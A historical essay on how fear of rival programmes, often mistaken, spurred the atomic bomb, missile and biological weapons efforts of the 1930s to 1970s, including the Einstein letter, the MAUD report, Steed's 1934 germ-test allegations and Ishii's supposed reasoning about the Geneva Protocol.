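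In June 1940 Briggs called together a technical group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and dissolved it at its first meeting. He explained that the government might spend half a million dollars and get no chain reaction, and Congress would then ask why the government had taken the advice of recent immigrants. Szilard recalled that work stood still for another six months before Columbia received a $40,000 contract.

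### The British report

The argument that changed American minds came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. In the spring of 1940 they calculated what would happen in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 most easily, and most people who had considered a bomb assumed that it would use them. In such a bomb, though, the heat would drive the uranium apart before much of it had split. Fast neutrons avoid this problem because each step of the reaction takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the eighty or so doublings needed to split a kilogram of uranium are over in less than a millionth of a second.

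Frisch and Peierls calculated that less than a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, but the true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the essential physics was still correct, and that the memorandum, which apparently took only a few days, gave officials something they could act on. The error probably helped, since it made the bomb look easier to build than it was.

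The two men secretly sent their memorandum to the British government, and a committee code-named MAUD studied the question. In 1941 its members concluded that an atomic bomb was too difficult for Britain but might not be very hard for the United States. American scientists at the time were inclined to think that reactors were feasible but that bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort during the war. According to Ord, the American programme had gone two years without considering fast neutrons.

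The British sent the MAUD report to Washington, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, about the report, and the case soon reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Bush took control of the work from Briggs's committee. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941, and in late 1942 the government decided to move towards producing bombs and brought in the Army Corps of Engineers. Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before this commitment and about $1.8 billion in the three after it.

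Wellerstein told Grace he doubts that the timeline of the bomb would have changed much if Einstein had never signed the letter. He thinks another part of the government would have set up a similar committee, perhaps the Navy, which was already looking into uranium. He allows that the letter may have kept a few scientists on the problem who would otherwise have gone to other war work. Grace also concluded that the Briggs committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The letter therefore passes the tests of exposure and action, since Roosevelt received it and acted on it, but it largely fails the counterfactual test.

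The fear of a German bomb meets that test better than Einstein's letter does, because it also drove the British work. Popp and colleagues think that Frisch and Peierls began out of scientific curiosity. In their memorandum, however, the two physicists raised the possibility that Germany was developing the weapon, said that no shelter would protect people from it, and concluded that the best reply would be a threat to use a similar bomb. Ord names fear of an unopposed German bomb as a key motive for setting up both the British and the American programmes. So even if the MAUD report mattered more than Einstein's letter, both warnings rested on the same belief about Germany.

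### What Germany did

Germany had a real uranium project, and for a while it was ahead. When the war began in September 1939, before Einstein's letter had reached Roosevelt, the Army Ordnance Office took over the Uranium Club, put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge, and recruited Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most eminent theoretical physicist.

Fear of a rival may have contributed to Germany's atomic project too. Heisenberg wrote after the war that, at about the time fighting broke out, news reached Germany that the American military was funding atomic research. Plokhy says it is unclear what news he meant, because the American government had not yet allocated money for a bomb. If Heisenberg remembered correctly, a false report about the Americans encouraged the German project while the Americans were worrying about Germany.

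The German uranium project stayed small. In December 1939 Heisenberg estimated that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235. Plutonium offered a more practical route, but Popp and colleagues find no sign in the project's technical reports that anyone pursued it. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time. The Army reviewed the project in February 1942 and decided to return it to a civilian research council. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb was out of reach and put resources into the V-2 rocket instead. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear work during the war and about 2 billion on the V-2.

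Historians disagree about how hard the scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading authority on the subject, thinks that they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had, even though the state never made the industrial effort. Popp and colleagues argue instead that nobody ever started a German bomb project. No German physicist produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for a decision. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) endorsed a more flattering explanation, that German physicists quietly agreed to play down the bomb so that they would not have to give it to Hitler. The best evidence against that is the secret British recordings of ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Popp and colleagues say the recordings show an "almost unbelievable" ignorance of how an atomic bomb works.

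There was some danger in 1940, however. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had started an aggressive, coordinated project by about the middle of 1940, though the chance of success was low. They rule out a German uranium bomb as too expensive and too difficult.

### When the Allies found out

German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by physicists whom any bomb project would have needed. Heisenberg also published a book on cosmic rays, from which Soviet scientists concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb. In Britain, Peierls went through the German literature for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme, a result he described as reassuring.

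German papers could not settle how far the Germans had got, because they might have been a deliberate deception. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to a security officer about a German paper on the half-life of uranium. Its open publication suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning the ignorance it showed. Preston (2017), in a student thesis on the intelligence effort, stresses that each source was fragmentary and argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case together pushed the Allies to build the bomb first.

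The Federation of American Scientists states that British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. American investigators reached the same conclusion more than a year later. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had sent a unit called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, states that by November 1944 the unit's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had determined that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

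### Why the work continued

The Americans did not stop when they learned this, partly because they had long thought of Japan as the target. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a group critical of nuclear weapons, points to a meeting on 5 May 1943 at which the Manhattan Project's governing committee preferred Japan to Germany because the Japanese were less likely to learn anything from a bomb that failed to explode. IEER's *Always the target* quotes an April 1945 memo in which Groves told the Secretary of War that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

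These documents show that the planners did not expect to drop the bomb on Germany, but the planners may still have feared a German bomb in 1943. Their stated reason for sparing Germany was that German physicists were good enough to learn from a dud, and a country can build a bomb to deter one enemy while planning to use it on another. Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon for first use. He thinks this explains why Szilard and others seem to have changed their minds about the bomb, when in fact the project's purpose had changed.

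Spending and momentum also kept the programme going. By Ord's figures, the Americans spent 51% of its total cost in 1944 alone. Popp and colleagues think the project had by then become too large to stop, and the war against Japan continued after Germany surrendered. Arjun Makhijani's *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (IEER, 2025) identifies December 1944 as the decisive moment, when it was clear that Germany had no viable project and those in charge chose to speed up to use the bomb before the war ended.

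Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was one of the few who left the project. He had seen how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb and doubted that Germany could manage it. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had stayed, unhappily, because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up on the bomb long before, he resigned and went back to England.

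The security services had a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy, and the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to the Pugwash history blog's *Rotblat* (2009). So scientists who might have followed him did not hear his reason from him, and he published his own account only in 1985. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story that he left on grounds of conscience alone is too simple. Still, Rotblat's conduct fits his stated motive better than does the conduct of colleagues who gave the same reason for joining but stayed after it no longer applied.

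### The warnings that reached Moscow

The fear of a German bomb also set off work in the Soviet Union, a country neither Szilard nor Einstein had in mind. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story by William Laurence, who shared Szilard's worries. He wrongly reported that every German scientist in the field had received orders to drop other research and work on uranium. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the article to his father Vladimir, a leading Soviet mineralogist. Vladimir wrote to the Academy of Sciences and then to the government, and by the end of July the Academy had a commission on uranium.

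Plokhy treats Laurence's article as the trigger for the Soviet project, and the steps from the article to the uranium commission are unusually well documented. The warning led to an earlier search for uranium but little more, and it did not lead to a bomb programme. When two physicists in Kharkiv proposed a uranium bomb that October, Soviet experts turned them down, and the head of the commission called the practical use of atomic energy a more or less distant aim. The German invasion in June 1941 halted the work.

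In 1940 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books says that their paper in the *Physical Review* drew no comment in the West. In 1942 Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume research and build its own.

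This is the clearest case of the signalling hazard. American and British physicists had stopped publishing to keep their work from Germany, and a Soviet reader inferred from their silence that the work was important. Ord doubts that this could realistically have been avoided once the secrecy began. The same thing happened on a smaller scale after the war. The first version of the official American report on the bomb included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed that sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion, and realised that the problem mattered.

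The effect of Flyorov's letter is harder to establish. Scientific Russia's *The Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born in 1913* reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Soviet spies in Britain and America were supplying far better information than Flyorov could infer from missing journal articles, so Stalin would probably have heard of the bomb without the letter. The Soviet project still had only about 20 scientists in 1943, and it grew rapidly after Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work.

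Germany does not seem to have drawn Flyorov's conclusion. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found very little published on the question and notes that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence about what it knew. Popp and colleagues think German scientists may well have suspected that their former colleagues were working on something secret. If so, they did not expand their own project in response.

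### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Americans feared they were losing another race, this time to the Soviet Union over intercontinental missiles. The Soviets tested one successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report, which warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles within a few years, perhaps as early as 1959. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate.

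Nikita Khrushchev increased the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, although his government had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. In 1961 American intelligence counted four operational Soviet missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* that the new figures invalidated the premise of his work. By then the United States was committed to a large missile force.

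Like the Germans with the atomic bomb, the Soviets could have built intercontinental missiles faster but had chosen not to. Alarm about a missile gap cannot explain why America began developing these missiles, because America had already tried to launch one in June 1957, before the Soviets succeeded. But the alarm could increase the speed and size of the American programme.

### Haydn Belfield's argument and the replies to it

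Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, uses these two cases to argue that people should make sure they are in a race before they start racing. In both, he says, able and well-meaning experts believed they were competing with a totalitarian power, so they lobbied for a crash programme and worked on it. The rival turned out not to be racing, and the main effect was to bring dangerous weapons forward. Belfield thinks the United States would not have made an effort as large as the Manhattan Project without the scientists' advocacy and labour, and that the spending, which reached 0.4% of national income in a single year, would have been harder to justify after the war. He suggests that the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that belief in a missile gap may have brought the build-up of missiles forward by about five years. He thinks countries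 might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if it had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death. He wrote with AI in mind, and worries that people who fear the technology will one day support a sprint to build it because they believe a rival has started.

The decade is a guess. By the end of the war British, American and Soviet physicists all knew that a bomb needed fast neutrons, and the rivalry between their governments would have given each a reason to build one even without a German threat. The argument is also stronger for the fear of Germany in general than for the Einstein letter. Einstein later called signing it the great mistake of his life, but if Wellerstein is right, the bomb would have been built without it.

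Critics answer that the warnings were reasonable given what people knew. A German had discovered fission, Heisenberg was still in Germany, and the German army had taken over uranium research. Even a small chance that Hitler alone would have atomic bombs justified spending a great deal of money to prevent it, as Rabi had argued to Fermi about a 10% risk of death. The critics add that a better chance of arms control in the 1950s would not have justified a greater risk of losing the war. Belfield accepts much of this and grants that the scientists were arguably right to join the project on the evidence they had.

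After 1942, the same evidence no longer justified the same confidence. Belfield and one of his critics later wrote an article together for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is poorly matched to the threats a state faces, and they urge governments to examine claims of a race dispassionately. During the war, that would have meant checking on Germany early and often, but Ord is surprised by how little the Allies spied on the German programme. Peierls had shown how much a physicist could learn from German journals, but Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied them systematically.

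## Wickham Steed's 1934 article and the Allied biological weapons programmes

Fear of Germany also contributed to the biological weapons programmes that Britain, Canada and the United States built up during the Second World War. The best-known public warning came in July 1934, when the journalist Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published "Aerial Warfare: Secret German Plans" in a British monthly, *The Nineteenth Century and After*. He claimed to have documents showing that German agents had used harmless bacteria to test how germs would spread through the underground railways of Paris and London. Nobody has established whether the documents were genuine.

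Nordmann (2008), in *The Tyranny of Experts*, a dissertation on how governments came to build biological weapons, argues that any account of these programmes must begin with Steed. He thinks misperception rather than military need drove them, but the dates only partly support him.

### The documents

Steed said his papers came from the air gas attack department of the German War Office. One was a letter dated July 1932, marked "strictly secret", with an illegible signature. Its attachment recommended large tests with a bacterium that doctors then thought harmless, because neither the German public nor foreign agents would notice such tests. Another paper called for measurements in the Paris Metro and the London Underground to match some already made in Berlin and Hamburg. Hitler had supposedly approved the work in May 1933, but it had begun before he took power.

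The strangest item was a dirty sheet of pencilled figures and abbreviations. Steed deciphered it as the record of a test in which German agents released bacteria around the Place de la Concorde in Paris at 2.47 p.m. on 18 August 1933 and measured the results exactly six hours later.

Steed did not let the public see the originals. The magazine's editor admitted in a note that there was no direct way to verify them, though Steed had given an assurance that experts had checked the science. The editor quoted an Italian proverb that if a story is not true, it is well invented. The editor added that even if the whole story was a forgery, the fact that somebody had troubled to forge it was "not without a sinister significance", and that ordinary citizens ought to realise what modern war threatened.

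That was a poor reason to publish. Forged papers would have been evidence about the forger, who might have been anyone, but the article would make readers more afraid of Germany whether the papers were real or not.

On 4 July a member of Parliament asked what the prime minister proposed to do about Steed's article. According to Hansard (1934), the official record of debates, Stanley Baldwin replied that he had seen the allegations and that Germany had officially denied them. He said the government already kept the vulnerability of the London Underground under constant observation as part of its air-raid precautions, and he declined to say more. If that was true, officials had been thinking about attacks on the Underground before the article appeared, though not necessarily about germs.

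The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War* urged readers not to direct all their anger at one government. Its writer reasoned that if the German War Office had scientists doing such experiments, other countries did too. The guess was right about France, which had been working on biological weapons since the early 1920s.

### Genuine or forged

Steed defended himself in a second article that August. He wrote that the facts as he knew them fitted only the hypothesis that the documents were "entirely genuine". Nobody can now check whether they were, because his executor could not find the papers and believed he might have destroyed them in 1939.

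Nordmann finds this suspicious. Steed had a strong sense of his own place in history and had described the papers as important, so destroying them would have been out of character unless he did not want others to examine them. Nordmann also notes that the pencilled sheet, supposedly written in great haste, contained bacterial counts as exact as 1,124,781. He asks why Germany would risk a test in Paris when it could have run one privately in a German city, and how a team could have spent six hours taking measurements in a busy Metro station without anyone questioning them. Steed was also hardly impartial. He had worked on propaganda against Germany during the First World War, and he later wrote a children's book that called Hitler a "pin-headed dunce".

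Nordmann doubts that Steed forged the papers himself, since Steed was not a biologist. He thinks somebody may have deceived Steed, and considers whether Germany planted the story so that its neighbours would fear a weapon it did not have. He also wonders whether Steed got the idea from John Buchan's 1919 thriller *Mr Standfast*, which includes a German plot to spread germs. Nordmann concedes that he has no proof.

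Some of these objections are weak. As Steed read the sheet, the agents measured the results six hours after the release, so they need not have stood in a station for six hours. They would also have learned little from a test in Berlin about the air currents in another city's tunnels. The missing originals are a more serious problem.

By contrast, the epidemiologist Martin Hugh-Jones, who wrote a study of the affair, told the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in a letter that he had left open the possibility of a forgery, "though I doubt it" (Hugh-Jones, 1991). He had sometimes wondered whether the Germans had forged everything themselves, but he thought their response too inept for that. Without the papers, neither he nor Nordmann could settle the matter.

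### Britain prepares its defences

Nordmann credits the articles with mobilising the British government. Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, sought expert opinion in strict confidence through the Medical Research Council. Hankey may have had other reasons to ask, but the three leading bacteriologists who replied, John Ledingham, William Topley and Stewart Ranken Douglas, certainly considered Steed's documents. In a cautious memorandum, they advised that biological warfare was unlikely but that the government could not disregard it. They added that if any power did experiment with such an attack in mind, its experiments would look very much like those Steed had described.

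That remark supports Steed less than it appears to. The three men could judge whether the experiments made scientific sense, but they had no way to know whether anyone had performed them. A forger with some training in bacteriology would have passed the same test.

In 1936 the Committee of Imperial Defence formed a subcommittee on bacteriological warfare, which worked on protection. By April 1937 the subcommittee had received a scheme for a wartime civilian bacteriological service. According to a review of Brian Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare*, Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service grew out of efforts to counter disease during war. If Steed's article helped bring about the laboratory service, it did some good, even if the German tests never happened.

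Weapons came later, and Britain did no serious experiments in the field until around 1940, according to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a survey of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 1940 the government set up a biological laboratory at Porton Down, the army's centre for research on chemical warfare. A review of Peter Hammond and Gradon Carter's *From Biological Warfare to Healthcare* places the laboratory's work on the margin between offensive and defensive knowledge. The two are hard to separate, since a scientist who wants to protect people from an attack has to find out what the attack would do.

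Britain sought a biological weapon of its own in March 1944, when Winston Churchill approved an initial order for 500,000 bombs. The politician Julian Lewis, in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, quotes him as reasoning that if the enemy used such weapons, "the only deterrent would be our power to retaliate".

That order came nearly ten years after Steed's article, and the work in between was not urgent. The review of Balmer's history describes repeated delays, shortages of money and a good deal of ambivalence about offensive research. If Steed's warning had persuaded ministers that Germany was about to attack with germs, they would presumably have moved faster.

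### Frederick Banting in Canada

In Canada the warning came from Frederick Banting, who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin and was the country's most famous doctor. He was also anxious to contribute as another European war approached, and threw himself into secret research on bacterial warfare (Library and Archives Canada, 2009).

*Canada's Biological Warfare Program*, a popular account from Today I Found Out, dates limited research in Canadian universities to 1937 and describes it as severely underfunded. Soon after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Banting persuaded senior officials to back a larger programme. He then raised half a million dollars from the distiller Samuel Bronfman and the department store owner John David Eaton.

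Banting's motives seem to have been mixed. Press for Conversion! (2002), a magazine that opposes the arms trade, quotes a book that describes him as driven by an obsessive belief that the Germans threatened civilisation. By this account, he called for total war against the German population with bacteriological weapons, which goes well beyond deterrence.

Banting also wanted a national committee on medical research. *Medical Research and the Second World War* recounts how he and A. G. L. McNaughton, president of the National Research Council, manoeuvred carefully to win support for one, which they obtained in 1938. The same history attributes the wartime growth of Canadian medical research to people who had long wanted better funding and seized the opportunity the war provided. Most of that research had nothing to do with weapons. But the committee developed close ties with British and American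 military research, according to Clio's Current's *Canada’s Secret History with Germ Warfare* (2014). Banting's ambitions for medicine and his fear of Germany therefore led him to make the same request of the same officials.

Connecting him with Steed is harder. Nordmann suggests that Buchan, who became governor general of Canada in the mid-1930s, might have given Banting the idea of biological weapons, but he admits that no written record supports this. He also mistakenly says that Buchan succeeded Mackenzie King, who never held the post.

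### The American committees

George Merck, who ran a large pharmaceutical company, directed the American programme from 1942 and wrote two official reports on it. In *Historical Report of War Research Service* (1944), he summarised Steed's article, called it highly sensational, and said the documents were possibly genuine. A year later, in *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, he wrote more guardedly that Steed's disclosures had stimulated further speculation, although their authenticity "was never proven".

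American officials therefore knew about Steed's warning, but Merck's chronology shows that it had little effect on them at first. In 1933, the year before the article, an army doctor named Leon Fox had surveyed the subject and concluded that biological weapons were more theoretical than practical. In 1940, six years after the article, government scientists met at the National Institute of Health to consider whether anyone might attack the United States with biological weapons. Opinion was divided, but most of them did not think the danger significant.

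Official opinion changed in 1941. In August, four months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, an assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson called a meeting of army officers and scientists. They decided that the army's Surgeon General would study defence and the Chemical Warfare Service would study offence. Merck supposed that the doctors' Hippocratic oath explained the division. In October, Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the whole field, and the academy appointed a secret committee under the bacteriologist Edwin Fred.

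Fred's committee reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible" and recommended offensive and defensive measures. Its members admitted that nobody could know the value of such weapons without experience of them. They argued that a nation at war will use any method that seems to offer an advantage, so the United States should study this one from every angle and prepare against it. This argument does not rely on any evidence about Germany and would apply to almost any weapon that might work.

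Stimson took the committee's warning to President Roosevelt in April. He called biological warfare "dirty business" but thought the country had to be prepared. He argued that no one could design a proper defence without thoroughly studying offence, and he did not rule out reprisals. He proposed putting a civilian agency in charge, partly because the public might otherwise suspect the War Department of planning to use the weapon. Roosevelt agreed on 15 May 1942. The new agency, the War Research Service, opened in August with Merck as its director, and its duties included developing weapons for retaliation.

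On 18 December 1943, according to Merck's 1944 report, the War Research Service asked permission to go beyond research and have weapons manufactured and stockpiled. Nordmann notes that in the same month the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, warned military chiefs that Germany might be planning a biological attack. He found no explanation of the basis for the warning.

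Merck did not claim that Steed had started any of this. He mentioned the article after describing German sabotage during the First World War, when agents in the United States infected horses and mules awaiting shipment to the Allies. Germany ran a similar operation in Romania. In the 1930s Germany was rearming, and other reports suggested that German, Italian and Japanese scientists were interested in germ warfare. The wartime sabotage had really happened, but Merck conceded in 1945 that the evidence of secret experiments between the wars was largely rumour.

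### Hitler's ban

In May 1942, the month Roosevelt approved the American programme, Hitler ordered that German research on biological weapons be strictly defensive. He repeated the order in March 1943. Steed's documents may still have been accurate, because they described tests from almost a decade before the ban. But the Allies began to build biological weapons in earnest after Germany, the enemy they feared most, had officially decided not to.

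Nobody is sure why Hitler made this choice. Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* mentions guesses that he remembered being gassed in the First World War and that he had a phobia of microbes.

Historians also disagree about how well Hitler's subordinates obeyed him. Walter Schreiber, a German army doctor, testified at Nuremberg that the high command had changed its view of bacterial weapons at a meeting in July 1943, and that Hitler had put Hermann Göring in charge of preparations. Kurt Blome, who coordinated the German research, told American interrogators that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had ordered him to develop an offensive capability without Hitler's approval. Neither man is an ideal witness, because Schreiber was a Soviet prisoner when he testified and Blome had good reason to blame Himmler.

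Klaus Reinhardt, a biologist who studied the records of an SS insect research institute at Dachau, believes its head was pursuing offensive work. Smithsonian Magazine's *Nazi Scientists Wanted to Use Mosquitoes to Send Diseases Behind Enemy Lines* quotes his view that Hitler left a loophole by demanding extreme efforts in defence. An expert quoted by National Geographic (2014) replied that even if the intention was offensive, the research was many steps from a usable weapon.

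Erhard Geissler, a German geneticist, wrote the chapter on Germany in SIPRI's *Biological and Toxin Weapons* (1999), the standard history of the early programmes. He judged the German work sporadic, incomplete and largely unsupported by the leadership. In *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II*, he and Jeanne Guillemin maintain that Hitler consistently kept to the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using such weapons. Geissler's argument about scale is the stronger one, because even if every disputed project was offensive, Germany had nothing to match the Allied effort.

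German officials were just as badly informed about the Allies. They received reports, mostly wrong, that their enemies were preparing biological attacks, and Geissler thinks their knowledge of foreign research motivated their own work. In 1944 Heinrich Kliewe, the bacteriologist who assessed this intelligence for the army, admitted that he had too little information from Britain and America to say how prepared they were.

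### Misperception and its rivals

Nordmann argues that fear, ignorance and prejudice produced the early biological weapons programmes, because governments deferred to experts and intelligence agencies whom nobody checked. There is much truth in this. Fred's committee met in secret, and Stimson relied on its authority when he wrote to Roosevelt. In France, two brothers named Sartory wrote that they could not swear to Steed's papers, but "we do not have the right to doubt them", reasoning that could justify precautions against any alleged threat.

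The story of the underground tests had its most direct effect in France. Davison (2005) reconstructs the events from the SIPRI history in *The Role of Scientific Discovery in the Establishment of the First Biological Weapons Programmes*. The French programme dated from 1922, when a naval chemist, André Trillat, wrote a report that stressed intelligence about German research. It slowed after 1926 and revived in 1935, as relations with Germany worsened. Press allegations about German tests in the underground railways of London, Paris and New York then led the French to carry out their own experiments in the Paris Metro. Steed was probably the original source of those allegations. If so, his warning led the French government to carry out the kind of test in Paris that he had accused Germany of carrying out there.

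German troops took over French biological laboratories when they conquered France in 1940, and some writers cited by Nordmann believe this discovery prompted Germany's wartime work. If so, a French programme that grew out of fear of Germany alarmed the Germans. Davison finds it ironic that belief in extensive German activity did so much to drive the French programme, and later the other Allied ones, when Germany was doing so little.

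Misperception explains less about Britain, Canada and the United States. All three began offensive work only after the war broke out, although Steed's claims had been public since 1934. American scientists assessed the danger in 1940 and were mostly unimpressed. The United States then entered the war, and by early 1942 Fred's committee was recommending offensive measures. A country at war spends more on weapons research than it would in peacetime, and its leaders worry more about unlikely attacks.

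The programmes may also have met a military need. Churchill wanted the bombs as a deterrent, and a government can reasonably want a deterrent against a weapon that the enemy might have. Britain may not have needed this one, since it could already retaliate with conventional bombing and poison gas, but that would be an error of strategy rather than of misjudging the threat. Some Allied fears were also correct, as Germany had used biological sabotage in the First World War and Japan had a large offensive programme in the Second.

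Nordmann's account of Germany weakens his own case. He says the Allies acted on misperceptions with little basis in reality, yet he also argues that Germany had the elements of an offensive programme both before and after Hitler's bans, and that American investigators were apparently wrong to judge the German work defensive. If he is right about Germany, the Allies were less mistaken than he claims. His thesis is stronger if Geissler is right that Germany did very little.

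The Canadian programme was partly a result of scientists' ambitions. Without Banting, Canada would probably have started later and on a smaller scale, though Britain and the United States would have had their own reasons to involve a close ally once they were working on these weapons.

If Steed had not published his article, the French would probably have resumed their research in 1935 anyway, perhaps without the Metro experiments. Britain might have formed its defensive subcommittee a year or two later. Probably little would have changed at Porton Down in 1940 or in Washington in 1942, where officials had the war, the record of German sabotage and a large published literature to consider. By 1941 American researchers had listed more than 200 papers on biological warfare, most of which described it as possible or probable.

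## The Japanese and Soviet biological weapons programmes

Japan and the Soviet Union ran two of the largest biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century, and writers have blamed Western actions for both. The evidence for these accounts is much weaker than their popularity suggests. In the Japanese account, the army doctor Ishii Shiro learned that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had outlawed germ warfare and concluded that germ warfare must work. Two other accounts concern the Soviet programme in the early 1970s. In one, scientists won funding for new weapons by pointing to Western genetic engineering and the alarm about it. In the other, American double agents convinced Moscow that the United States was still working on weapons it had publicly given up.

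### What the Geneva Protocol banned

Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but left states free to develop, make and store them. It bound a state only towards others that had ratified it, and if an enemy broke the agreement, the state could lawfully reply in kind. Nordmann counts 42 parties that added reservations, and thinks these reservations might have let them use biological weapons in a future war.

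Japan signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so the treaty did not yet formally bind Japan when it attacked Chinese cities with germ weapons. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, nevertheless calls these attacks a direct violation of the Protocol. Nearly all scholars now regard the ban as binding on every state.

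The Protocol came to cover bacteriological weapons almost by accident. The delegates had come to Geneva to regulate the arms trade. The United States proposed restricting exports of poison gas, and Poland asked the conference to cover bacteriological weapons too. The drafters forgot the Polish addition more than once. On 8 June General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, the head of the Polish delegation, made an impassioned speech to have it put back, and nobody objected. The year before, scientists advising the League of Nations had judged germ warfare a future possibility rather than an immediate threat.

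Poland had suffered severe epidemics during and after the First World War, and it shared a long border with Soviet Russia, which did not attend the conference. Newspapers had reported that the Soviets were working on bacteriological weapons. The historian Andrzej Krajewski wrote in 2020 that Polish intelligence had learned of Soviet experiments with microbes and that this information persuaded the Americans. Zanders thinks this would explain a lot, but nobody knows what the intelligence contained. If Krajewski is right, the clause that supposedly inspired Japan was a response to a warning about the Soviet Union.

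### The evidence for Ishii's reasoning

In the popular version of the Ishii story, which David Barrett tells in an article for Warfare History Network, Ishii thought anything bad enough to outlaw must be effective. Nordmann writes instead that Ishii expected most countries to give up biological weapons after signing the Protocol, so that Japan would gain an advantage by having them.

In Barrett's version, the ban convinced Ishii that the weapon was powerful, which would make the treaty an attention hazard. In Nordmann's, Ishii could have already believed this and concluded from the ban only that Japan's rivals would be defenceless. He would have been wrong in the first case because the delegates banned germ weapons in response to Poland's worries, without evidence that such weapons worked. He would have been wrong in the second because the treaty did not require anyone to give up germ weapons,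 and France already had a programme.

The errors do not disprove the story, since people do act on mistaken inferences, but nobody seems to know where it comes from. Tsuneishi, the leading Japanese specialist, introduces it with "It is said" and names no source. Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, reports that Ishii was a convert to biological warfare by 1926, but does not mention the Protocol as a reason. Nordmann cites two later histories, by Harris and Jeanne Guillemin, but does not quote anything Ishii wrote at the time or anyone who heard him give that reason.

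The best lead is a report on the Geneva conference by Harada, a junior army doctor. Several writers say it influenced Ishii, but Nordmann points out that none of them explains how, and that the report has apparently disappeared. Citing Harris, he adds that nobody else in the Japanese government seems to have paid attention to it. Ishii could still have heard about the ban through the report.

Better evidence may no longer exist. Johnson (2021) notes in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731’s Human Experimentation* that the Japanese army burned almost all the records of the experiments at the end of the war. Much of what historians know comes from the 1949 Khabarovsk trial, in which the Soviet Union tried twelve captured Japanese servicemen. Ishii was not among them. He had returned to Japan, where American officials protected him from prosecution in exchange for his research data.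 Even if he told his interrogators that the Protocol had inspired him, that would be poor evidence of what he had thought twenty years earlier.

The story about Ishii's reasoning is therefore hearsay. The story is consistent with the dates, since accounts place the start of his interest between 1925 and 1927, but other explanations fit them equally well. In 1926 he was finishing a doctorate in microbiology and belonged to several ultranationalist secret societies. Harris describes him as brilliant, unstable, and eager to advance both his country and his career. Ishii also wanted army doctors to have more prestige, which a weapon of their own would give them. According to Nordmann, biological weapons were also attractive because they did not require iron, which Japan had difficulty obtaining.

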